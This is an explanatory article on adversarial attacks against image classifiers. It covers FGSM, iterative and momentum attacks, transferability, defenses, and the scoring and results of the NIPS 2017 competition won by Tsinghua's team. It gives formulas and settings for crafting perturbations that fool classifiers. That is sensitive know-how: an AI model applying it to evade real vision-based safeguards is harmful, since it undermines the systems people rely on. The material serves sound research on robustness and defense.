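# Tsinghua's win in the NIPS 2017 adversarial attack and defense competition, and what followed

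## Adversarial examples and what was believed about them by mid-2017

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph, and the change is so faint that a person sees the same picture, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. In 2017 Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, ran a contest at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, that set programs that alter images against classifiers built to resist them. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, competing as TSAIL, won all three tracks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the team's attack, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues,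 2017) describes its defense. Both methods respond to what researchers had found, or thought they had found, in the previous four years.

### From pixels to a label, and back

A digital colour image is a list of numbers between 0 and 255, three per pixel. An image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common size for the classifiers discussed here, has about 268,000 numbers. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, and the last layer outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Classifiers for ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, output 1,000 logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The label is the class with the highest probability.

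Training a network requires a measure of how wrong its output is, called the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where x is the image and y its true class. It is near zero when the network gives the true class a probability near one, and it rises as that probability falls. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ(x, y). This gradient has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all the entries in one pass.

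Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the first report of adversarial examples in deep networks. They used a slow numerical optimizer to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they found one for every image they tried. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

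x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The perturbation size ε is the most that any pixel value may change. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so each pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation for why such small shifts matter, starting with a unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn. This change grows with n even though no single pixel moves further, so with a quarter of a million inputs, many invisible changes add up to a large one. They argued that networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because networks behave in a nearly linear way over short distances.

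The straight-line estimate gets worse with distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore broke the move into many small steps and computed a fresh gradient at each one. This is the iterative version, I-FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and within the range 0 to 255. They set the step size α to 1, and their rule for the number of steps gives 20 at ε = 16. In most of their experiments they kept ε to 16 or less, because people see changes up to that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017, is the same procedure started from a random point within the ε limit. It became the standard iterative attack.

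Both formulas as written describe non-targeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, so each formula replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

### What the attacker knows

To compute ∇ₓJ an attacker needs the network itself. Someone who has all of it, including any defense, can mount a white-box attack. A no-query black-box attack is much harder: the attacker does not know the model and cannot test inputs on it. The 2017 contest used this setting. (Between the two stands an attacker who cannot look inside the model but can send it images and observe the answers.)

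An oblivious attack is easy to confuse with a white-box one because the attacker has the classifier and computes gradients on it, but doesn't know that a defense has been placed in front of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) called this attacker a zero-knowledge adversary and treated the attack as the weakest test of a defense. The difference matters for the Tsinghua defense because Liao and colleagues reported results against "white-box" attacks that, as they conceded in a footnote, Carlini and Wagner would call oblivious.

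Black-box attacks are possible because of transferability, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another. The attacker makes examples using their own model, called a surrogate, and hopes they also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transferability on small images of handwritten digits. Examples made for one network fooled a smaller network 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise never did.

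### Strong attacks that stay at home

By 2017 researchers thought that the stronger an attack was on the model used to create it, the worse it tended to transfer to other models. Most of the evidence came from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made adversarial examples on Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet network, at ε = 16, and tested them on other networks. They tried FGSM, I-FGSM and an iterative attack that targeted the class the network rated least likely.

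| Attack, made on Inception v3 | Error on Inception v3 | Error on Inception v4 | Share of successes that transfer to Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 45% | 47% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 42% | 33% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 27% | 9% |

The last column shows that the attack that never failed against the network it was built on hardly transferred to others. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that there "might be an inverse relationship" between an attack's success on its source network and its ability to transfer. They offered overfitting to one network's parameters as a possible reason, but said they had not investigated further. In their abstract, they stated more firmly that one-step attacks were the best choice for black-box use.

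The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM is smaller in the middle columns. If the attacker alters every image and counts the errors on the other network, FGSM leads by three points. Much of the gap in the last column arises because I-FGSM succeeds on more images to begin with, presumably including harder ones. Only the least-likely-class attack does badly on both measures. Its 27% error rate is not far above the roughly 22% that Inception v3 gets wrong with no attack.

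Dong and colleagues later got a similar result. FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled that network 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2% of the time, while I-FGSM examples fooled them 100% and 22.8% of the time. They argued that FGSM's single step "underfits" the model because the loss is not linear over so large a step, whereas I-FGSM's small greedy steps settle into a poor local maximum specific to one network. They added momentum for this reason.

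### Attacking several models at once

Another way to improve transfer was to make examples that fool several networks together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, reasoned that an image which fools several models at once probably exploits something they share, and so should fool one more. They took a weighted average of the models' output probabilities, treated the result as a single classifier, and attacked that. For a targeted attack with k models and target label t, they minimized

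−log(α₁p₁(t | x′) + … + αₖpₖ(t | x′)) + λ · d(x, x′)

where the weights α add up to one and d measures how far the image has moved. In practice they set λ to zero and let the optimizer's step size govern the distance.

Liu and colleagues tested ensemble attacks on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. They made adversarial examples on four networks and checked whether these transferred to the fifth, the hold-out model, with each network taking a turn in that role. Targeted examples made on a single network got another network to give the chosen label at most 4% of the time, while those made on four networks succeeded on the hold-out model between 11% and 46% of the time, depending on the network. Non-targeted examples made on four networks reduced the hold-out model's accuracy to at most 6%. The images also worked on Clarifai, a commercial service whose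 model and training data Liu and colleagues knew nothing about. By their own subjective count, 18% of the targeted images made on the ensemble drew labels close to the target, compared with 2% of those made on one network.

However, Liu and colleagues allowed large changes to the images. They measured change by its root mean square over all pixel values, which averaged about 17 for the non-targeted ensemble attack and about 30 for the targeted one. An image in which no value moves by more than 16 cannot exceed 16 on that measure, so their typical examples would have broken the limit that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio worked under.

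The size of the allowed change may also explain a finding that conflicts with the supposed trade-off. In the single-model tests, where the average change was about 23, FGSM transferred worse than a 100-step optimization attack. When Liu and colleagues limited the optimizer to very small changes, its examples stopped transferring well. So how much iterating hurt transfer probably depended on how large a change the attacker could make.

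The reason adversarial examples transfer was even less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that different networks learn similar weights, so one perturbation lines up with all of them. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another. The networks' decision boundaries around the correct label did line up closely in the slices they plotted, and they took this as a partial explanation of transfer.

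### The defenses of the day

Defenders had four main ideas. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Input filtering is meant to clean the image before classification, for instance with JPEG compression or a median filter. Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a test that rejects suspicious inputs. Gradient masking makes the gradient ∇ₓJ useless to the attacker, by design or by accident, while leaving the boundaries between classes roughly where they were.

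Gradient masking fails against transfer attacks because the attacker can use a surrogate model's gradients to make examples that cross the same boundaries. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reported experiments that supported this. A model trained to resist small perturbations still misclassified up to 71.25% of the examples made on a surrogate, although training with perturbations twice as large stopped the attack.

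Adversarial training looked like the most promising defense, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio were the first to apply it to ImageNet. They replaced half of each training batch with one-step adversarial examples. At ε = 16, accuracy against one-step attacks rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. Against the iterative least-likely-class attack, the trained network's accuracy was only 1.5%. They saw this weakness as less serious because iterative examples transfer poorly between models, so a black-box attacker could make little use of them.

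*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that adversarially trained networks were less robust than they had seemed. One-step examples computed on an adversarially trained Inception v3 caused 26.6% errors on that network, but examples transferred from an ordinary Inception v4 caused 36.3%. An attack with full knowledge of the network should do better than one without it, so the network's gradients were misleading the attack. When the attack moved the image a small random distance before taking the gradient step, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Training had distorted the network's loss surface close to each image, where the one-step attack computes its gradient, and much of the apparent robustness came from this effect, called gradient masking.

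Their remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which the source of the adversarial examples rotates, batch by batch, between the network being trained and several finished networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken the examples made on the fixed networks by masking its own gradients, and it also meets a wider range of perturbations. They then attacked the trained network with examples made on hold-out models, using five methods that included FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD. In the paper's revised version, the most damaging of these attacks caused an error rate of 27.0% on their best network, an Inception ResNet v2, compared with 34.5% for the same architecture with ordinary adversarial training and 44.4% with none. The new network's error rate on clean images was 20.2%.

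Tramèr and colleagues found that FGSM did the most damage of the transferred attacks, and that attacking all the hold-out models together, as Liu and colleagues had done, was no more effective. They reported that a white-box iterative attack still broke the network, and argued that black-box security was the more tractable goal. Liao and colleagues called Tramèr's defense the state of the art for large images. The obvious alternative, training on PGD examples, had worked on small images, but nobody scaled it to ImageNet until *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which used 53 machines in parallel.

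The evidence for most published defenses was weaker, because the people who proposed them had also chosen the attacks used to test them. Carlini and Wagner took ten detection methods from seven recent papers and beat every one. One detector, which added an extra "adversarial" class, caught nearly all FGSM examples and 98.5% of those from a stronger attack when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at the defended network, it succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger on average. They had earlier examined defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, and concluded in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it had "only limited value".

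Even honest defenders can overestimate their defenses, because they test against the attacks they know, often the ones they had in mind while designing the defense, and a real attacker can invent others. Carlini and Wagner advised authors to stop relying on FGSM alone and to show that an attacker who knows the defense still fails. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explained in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the contest's organizers instead wanted independent teams, with their own reasons to win, to build the attacks that each defense would face. They considered this less conclusive than a proof but closer to real conditions than a defender's own test.

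## The contest of July to October 2017: rules, scoring and results

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google Brain organized the contest. They wanted both attackers and defenders to face independent opponents, because someone who publishes a new attack that beats a defense may not know whether the attack is strong or whether they set up the defense badly. Their longer-term reason was that weaknesses like adversarial examples might one day let someone take control of very powerful AI systems.

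NIPS held a competition track for the first time that year. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), its reviewers accepted five of 23 proposed contests. Some of the others offered prizes of $10,000 or expensive hardware, but the adversarial contest offered its top entrants only the chance to give a talk or show a poster at the conference. Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, handled the uploads and the leaderboard, and Google ran the programs on its cloud machines.

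The press covered the contest in July, before there were any results. MIT Technology Review published "AI Fight Club Could Help Save Us from a Future of Super-Smart Cyberattacks". Futurism's *Google’s AI Fight Club Will Train Systems to Defend Against Future Cyberattacks* (2017) repeated Goodfellow's prediction that "the bad guys" would automate their attacks with machine learning. InsideHook's *How an AI Fight Club Could Save Us from the World’s Worst* (2017) called the contest a glimpse of future cyberwarfare. The contest itself involved only the labelling of photographs.

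### The rules

The contest had three tracks: non-targeted attack, targeted attack and defense. Attack programs received an image and returned an altered copy. In the targeted track, they also received a target class. Entrants in the defense track submitted a classifier. The organizers ran every attack on the same images, then ran every defense on all the altered images. Attackers could not see the defenses or test images on them, so they had to make images that would fool classifiers in general.

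The organizers announced the contest in May 2017 and opened it on 4 July. They held optional development rounds on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September so teams could see how their programs did against others. Only the final round, with a deadline of 1 October, counted towards the ranking.

Teams received 1,000 images for development, and the organizers kept another 5,000 secret for the final. The organizers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This probably favoured clear pictures, since the classifier had already labelled each one correctly. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the test data was "easy" by design. Their network labelled 97.9% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with about 80% of ordinary ImageNet images. A defense that scored 95% in the contest would therefore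 have scored much lower on ordinary photographs.

Programs received the images in batches of 100. For each batch, the organizers drew the perturbation limit ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 and gave the value to the attack program. If an attack changed a pixel value by more than ε, the organizers reduced the change to ε before passing the image to any defense. At least one team did not expect only four values and prepared its attack for every whole number from 4 to 16.

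Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image, and lost any work it had not finished by then. This limit mattered most to attackers. An iterative attack on several networks has to compute a gradient through each network at each step, so the limit restricted how many networks and steps a team could use. TSAIL's non-targeted attack took a median of 423 seconds per batch, and the third-place attack took 497.

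### How the points added up

An attack earned one point each time it fooled one defense on one image, and a defense earned one point for each altered image it labelled correctly. Dividing the total by the number of points available gave a score between 0 and 1. Let N be the number of images, Iₖ the k-th image, yₖ its true label and tₖ its target label. D is the set of defenses that count, A is the set of attacks that count, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The three scores are then:

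Non-targeted attack a:  (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ ]

Targeted attack a:  (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ, tₖ)) = tₖ ]

Defense d:  (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

A non-targeted attack's score is the share of all pairings of an attacked image with a defense in which the defense gave a wrong label. For a targeted attack, only the chosen wrong label counts. A defense's score is its average accuracy over both kinds of attack.

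A program that crashed or ran out of time earned nothing for the images it missed. It also dropped out of the set used to score its opponents, so nobody could gain by making an opponent's program crash.

These formulas give every opponent equal weight, so a defense gains as much from withstanding the weakest attack as from withstanding the best one, and an attack gains as much from fooling an unprotected classifier as from fooling a well-defended one.

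### The results

The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. According to *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), the teams behind them had 153, 107 and 187 members respectively, though many people entered more than one track. The table gives the leading entries, the best of the organizers' own baselines in each track, and one lower-placed defense that matters later. The worst-case score is a defense's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most, or a non-targeted attack's success against the defense that resisted it best. The organizers computed it after the contest and did not use it in the ranking.

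| Track | Rank | Entry | Score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1 | TSAIL | 0.953 | 0.118 |
| | 2 | iyswim | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| | 3 | Anil Thomas | 0.915 | 0.267 |
| | 4 | erko | 0.912 | 0.292 |
| | 5 | Stanford & Suns | 0.911 | 0.068 |
| | 24 | Rafael Moraes | 0.872 | 0.536 |
| | 56 | Baseline: ensemble adversarial training | 0.773 | 0.019 |
| Non-targeted attack | 1 | TSAIL | 0.782 | 0.136 |
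| | 2 | Sangxia | 0.777 | 0.341 |
| | 3 | Stanford & Suns | 0.774 | 0.272 |
| | 4 | iwiwi | 0.769 | 0.135 |
| | 5 | toshi_k | 0.756 | 0.332 |
| | 44 | Baseline: FGSM | 0.346 | 0.017 |
| Targeted attack | 1 | TSAIL | 0.402 | 0 |
| | 2 | Sangxia | 0.369 | 0 |
| | 3 | FatFingers | 0.368 | 0 |
| | 24 | Baseline: iterative, 20 steps | 0.200 | 0 |

The organizers also published the raw points. TSAIL's defense earned 691,044 points. Dividing that by its exact score, 0.953164, gives 725,000 available points, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images each. TSAIL's non-targeted attack earned 410,363 points and scored 0.781644, which gives 525,000 available points, or 105 defenses. Eleven of the 156 attacks and two of the 107 defenses therefore seem to have dropped out because they failed on some images.

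TSAIL clearly won the defense track. Its classifier mislabelled 33,956 altered images, 39% fewer than the runner-up's 55,445. It also clearly won the targeted track, with 17,555 more hits than the second-placed attack. In the non-targeted track, TSAIL beat Sangxia by only 2,514 hits out of 525,000, or about 24 images per defense. That margin was roughly half of what an attack could score against a single defense, so adding or removing one defense could have changed the winner.

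The best attack succeeded 78% of the time, while the best defense failed less than 5% of the time. Both results were possible because each was scored against all the opposing entries, many of which were weak. About half of the defenses ranked below a baseline network that any team could have submitted unchanged. About half of the non-targeted attacks ranked below plain FGSM, and more than 60% of the targeted attacks ranked below a standard iterative method. The two winning scores measure success against average opposition, so they are weak evidence of how the best attacks fared against the best defenses.

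The baseline defense was Tramèr and colleagues' best network, an Inception ResNet v2. In the first development round it came first among 70 submissions with 95.3%, ahead of the runner-up's 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released it publicly, and by October it scored 77.3% and ranked 56th. Better attacks in general must explain part of the fall, but the release also let anyone compute gradients on the network directly.

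Tramèr and colleagues report that most of the final defenses built on the network they had released. Attackers could not see a finished defense, but they could often guess its main component and have a copy of it. This made the contest easier for them than a strict no-query setting.

### How the runners-up worked

TSAIL won both attack tracks with an iterative attack that adds momentum and targets several networks at once. It won the defense track with a network that removes the perturbation before classification. Its closest rivals used quite different ideas, especially in defense.

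*NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, describes the second-placed defense, which they entered as team iyswim. It enlarges the image from 299 pixels a side to a random size between 310 and 330, then places it at a random position inside a black frame of 331 by 331 pixels, which allows 3,794 combinations of size and position. The final entry processed 30 random versions of each image, mirrored about half of them, and averaged the predictions of Tramèr's network. Xie and colleagues reasoned that if iterative attacks overfit to one network, a small shift or change of scale should disrupt them. The defense raised the network's score from 0.773 to 0.924 with no further training. Attackers in the contest did not know about the random resizing and placement. Xie and colleagues reported that even attackers who did know could not break the defense completely, but other researchers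 overturned that finding in 2018.

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, an independent researcher who competed as erko, took fourth place in defense with an even simpler method. His program smooths the image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of a two-by-two block, and then averages the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. In his tests at ε = 16, the filter helped most when the attacker had built the examples on the same four adversarially trained networks used in the defense, cutting their error rate from 100% to 39.4%. It was much less useful against an attack built on seven ordinary networks. There it lowered the error rate of a hold-out Inception v4 only from 80.6% to 75.6%, and it raised the error rate of the four adversarially trained networks from 28.8% to 35.0%.

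All of these were oblivious attacks, since Berdibekov computed them on the networks without the filter. He noted that by the end of the contest, some attackers were making smoother perturbations that fooled filtered defenses 50 to 60% of the time.

Among the attackers, Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile Communications, working alone, came second in both tracks. His non-targeted attack runs I-FGSM on seven networks. Its main addition is to alter the image before computing each gradient, by shifting the pixel values slightly at random and warping the image a little, as a change of camera angle would. It averages the gradients over a few such samples, so the perturbation has to work on varied versions of the image. To save time, it drops undefended networks from later steps, because they are usually fooled after three or four. At ε = 16, the attack fooled a hold-out Inception v4 on 91.7% of images,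 and two hold-out networks with ensemble adversarial training on 62.8% and 58.1%.

Huang had to switch the warping off for targeted attacks because it usually led networks to give a wrong label but seldom the chosen one, even when the attack had full access to them. Other teams also found targeted attacks hard to transfer. FatFingers, which came third, had success rates close to zero when it tried targeted examples made on one network against another. The Tsinghua team wrote that it saw no transfer at all, and so aimed at networks that it expected defenders to use. Its 40% success rate therefore probably reflects how many defenders had reused public networks more than any ability to make an unknown network give a chosen label.

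Team iwiwi, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, trained a neural network to turn a clean image directly into an adversarial one, instead of using the step-by-step approach. Eight classifiers supplied the training signal, and the network also received the gradients of Tramèr's released model as an extra input. According to Preferred Networks, the training ran on 128 graphics processors, and what began as a side project took up nearly all of the team's working hours by the end. The trained attack took a median of 76 seconds per batch, less than a fifth of TSAIL's time. Its images look unlike those of the other teams. Without being trained to do so, the network flattened fine textures such as a panda's fur and added patterns like the edges of puzzle pieces, and many classifiers labelled the images "jigsaw puzzle".

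### Does the ranking survive a harder test?

Ranking by worst-case score gives a very different order. The most damaging attack reduced TSAIL's defense to 11.8% accuracy, which placed it fourth among the top five defenses by this measure. Rafael Moraes, who finished 24th, had the best worst-case score of any defense, 53.6%. According to Tramèr and colleagues, he randomly perturbed each image before passing it to their released network, and the 53.6% holds even against attacks that other teams had designed with full access to that network. TSAIL's non-targeted attack was also fourth among the top five, at 13.6%, while Huang's had the best worst-case score in that track, 34.1%. Every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero, so this measure cannot rank them.

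A defense could win despite such a collapse because its score was averaged over 145 attacks. Losing every image to one attack would lower the score by only 0.7 percentage points, and TSAIL led by three.

Average accuracy makes a defense look safer than it is, because a real attacker does not pick a method at random from 145 candidates, most of them mediocre. Worst-case accuracy is closer to the usual standard in security, where one working attack is enough. But it assumes that the attacker has found the right method, which an attacker who cannot query the target has no way to check. It also depends on a single attack, so one unusual entry can ruin a score. Even so, the drop from 95% accuracy on average to 12% in the worst case shows that TSAIL's defense had a serious weakness, which someone in the contest had exploited without seeing the defense.

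Tramèr and colleagues credited their own method, ensemble adversarial training, for the better results against the strongest attack. The figures fit this only loosely. Their network alone had a worst-case score of 1.9%, the lowest in the table. Liao and colleagues write that two of the four networks in TSAIL's defense also had this training. Moraes's result suggests that random changes to the input accounted for much of the protection, at least against attackers who did not expect them.

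A participant tried a third way of ranking, modelled on PageRank, Google's method for rating web pages by the links they receive from other highly rated pages. In this ranking, success against a strong opponent counts for more than success against a weak one. It put iwiwi first among the non-targeted attacks. Preferred Networks took this as a sign that the attack was especially effective against the top defenses, perhaps because it differed so much from the attacks those defenses were designed to stop. But iwiwi's worst-case score of 13.5% was no better than TSAIL's, so at least one defense stopped it almost completely. The non-targeted track had no clear best entry, since the leading four attacks were within 1.3 points of each other on average and came in a different order on each measure.

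### What the organizers concluded

Kurakin and colleagues judged that the contest had met its aims. They cited the press coverage and the more than 100 teams in the final round as evidence of wider awareness, and the top entries' growing lead over the baselines from round to round as evidence of technical progress. They concluded from the best defense's 95% accuracy that practical systems "may be able to achieve reasonable level of robustness" against black-box attacks, but granted that worst-case accuracy was lower. This was optimistic, given that the best worst-case score in a field of 107 was 53.6% on easy images.

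In 2018 Kurakin helped organize a successor contest. He and his co-organizers wrote in the proposal that defending against attacks that cannot query the model is "much simpler" than resisting attacks made for that model, so the new rules let an attack query each defense up to 1,000 times per image. Brendel and colleagues also stopped averaging over all opponents, which had let a defense make up for failing against a strong attack by withstanding many weak ones. For each image, they took the smallest change that any of the five best attacks had used to fool the defense, and the defense's score was the median size of those changes.

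## The winning attacks: momentum and an ensemble of models

TSAIL built both of its attack entries on I-FGSM, which takes many small steps. The team added a running total of past gradients, known as momentum, and computed the gradients on several networks at once. Dong and colleagues named the method the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM. Their first preprint is dated 17 October 2017, 16 days after the contest's deadline, so no rival could have read it while preparing an entry. The final paper appeared in June 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

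### One step of the attack

The attacker chooses a perturbation size ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ. Starting from the original image x₀ = x and an empty total g₀ = 0, the program repeats two lines T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁),  where α = ε/T

The first line updates the running total g. It multiplies the old total by the factor μ, which shrinks it unless μ = 1, and adds the new gradient divided by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The division gives every gradient the same overall size, so steps with larger gradients don't count for more.

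Dong and colleagues divided by the norm because they noticed that the gradients differed in scale from one iteration to the next. Cross-entropy loss makes this likely, because its gradient with respect to the true class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability that the network gives that class. At p = 0.99 the gradient is −0.01, but once the attack has pushed p down to 0.01 it is −0.99, about a hundred times larger in magnitude. Without the division, the gradients computed after the network had already misclassified the image would far outweigh the earlier ones. Dong and colleagues used the L1 norm but wrote that any other measure of size would do. The division would change nothing in I-FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign.

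The second line moves every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of the running total. At ε = 16 and T = 10, α is 1.6. Ten steps in the same direction add up to 16, so the attack cannot exceed ε and needs clipping only to keep pixel values between 0 and 255. If μ = 0, the total contains only the latest gradient and the method is the same as I-FGSM.

An image with two pixel values is enough to show the difference. Let μ = 1 and α = 1.6, and suppose the first normalized gradient is (0.6, −0.4) and the second is (−0.1, −0.9).

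| | Signs at step 1 | Signs at step 2 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | (+, −) | (−, −) | (0, −3.2) |
| MI-FGSM | (+, −) | (+, −) | (3.2, −3.2) |

Both attacks take the same first step, so they compute the same second gradient, which is slightly negative for the first pixel, at −0.1. I-FGSM moves that pixel as far for −0.1 as it did for the earlier 0.6, which undoes its first step. MI-FGSM adds the two gradients, gets (0.5, −1.3), and continues in the same direction. Any μ above one sixth would give the same result here, because 0.6μ − 0.1 would still be positive.

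### Results with one surrogate

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on seven ImageNet networks. Four had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet v2-152. The other three were Tramèr and colleagues' networks with ensemble adversarial training. Two were versions of Inception v3, trained with ensembles of three and four networks, and the third was an Inception ResNet v2, the contest's best baseline defense. The test images were 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that all seven networks labelled correctly, so the success rate is the share of altered images that a network got wrong.

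This table gives the success rates, in percent, of examples made on Inception v3 with ε = 16, ten iterations and μ = 1.

| Network tested | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet v2-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training (3) | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
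| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training (4) | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

Momentum roughly doubled I-FGSM's success rate on networks other than the surrogate used to craft the adversarial examples, without reducing it on the surrogate itself. The gain was similar with other surrogates. Across the twelve pairings of one ordinary network with another, MI-FGSM succeeded between 1.8 and 3.0 times as often as I-FGSM, and it beat FGSM in all twelve.

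The supposed trade-off between attack strength and transfer held in ten of the same twelve pairings, where I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM. In the other two, I-FGSM examples made on Inception v4 or Inception ResNet v2 transferred slightly better to Inception v3 than FGSM examples did.

The networks with ensemble adversarial training mostly resisted the attacks. With the best single surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled the defended Inception ResNet v2 on only 15.7% of images.

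Dong and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time, always attacking Inception v3. They tried 21 values of μ between 0 and 2, and success on the other ordinary networks peaked at around μ = 1, where the running total is a plain sum of all the gradients so far. Above 1, old gradients count for more than new ones. With μ = 2 and ten steps, the first gradient has 512 times the weight of the last. As μ grows without limit, the total always keeps the sign of the first gradient, so the ten small steps add up to the one large step of FGSM. Setting μ to 0 gives I-FGSM, so the attack that transferred best lies between I-FGSM and FGSM.

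Later work mostly kept the decay factor μ at 1. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) tested seven iterative attacks and found the best transfer with μ at 1.0 or 1.2. It also found that several momentum attacks improved with steps larger than the original ε/T, so the original step size was probably not the best choice. Even so, *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) ran MI-FGSM as a baseline with the original ε = 16, ten iterations, steps of 1.6 and μ = 1.

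The effect of momentum is clearest when the number of iterations changes. With one iteration, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are the same attack. As Dong and colleagues raised the number from one to ten, I-FGSM's success rate on unseen networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) confirmed that momentum makes success rates more stable as iterations increase, but found that shrinking the steps during the attack made them even more stable.

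A last experiment varied ε from 1 to 40, with the step size fixed at 1. Success on ResNet v2-152 rose roughly linearly for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM, which can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller perturbation. On Inception v3 itself, FGSM got worse at large ε, as expected if a linear approximation of the loss fails over long distances.

### Steadier directions or longer perturbations

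Dong and colleagues attributed the better transfer to momentum helping the attack avoid poor local maxima of the loss. Different networks have similar but not identical decision boundaries, so one network may mislabel images in a small pocket near the original where other networks don't. I-FGSM always follows the latest gradient, so it can easily get stuck in such a pocket. Momentum should carry the attack past it, much as a heavy ball rolls through small dips in the ground.

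As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, averaged over 1,000 images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, though the plotted scale runs only from 0.86 to 1.

This measurement only weakly supports the explanation. A running total is bound to change direction more slowly than its latest term, so the result mainly confirms that momentum steadies the steps, as intended. It doesn't establish that steadiness makes the examples transfer, or that I-FGSM's failures sit in pockets of the kind described. Dong and colleagues wrote only that steadier directions can explain the difference "in some sense".

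In the conference version, Dong and colleagues offered a second explanation. Steadier directions make the perturbation's L2 norm larger, and this alone might help it transfer. The L2 norm is the overall length of the perturbation, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two perturbations can both respect ε = 16 and have very different L2 norms, because ε limits only the largest single change. In the two-pixel example, the L2 norms are 3.2 for I-FGSM and 4.5 for MI-FGSM. In a full ten-step attack, a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step changes by 16, but if the direction at each step were random, the typical change would be 1.6 × √10, or about 5.

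Some of momentum's advantage over I-FGSM may well come from this extra length, but its advantage over FGSM can't. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full 16 unless the value reaches black or white first, so no attack under the same limit can make a longer perturbation. Yet when the attacks were made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4, MI-FGSM succeeded on 48.8% of images and FGSM on 28.2%, so the direction of the perturbation must matter too.

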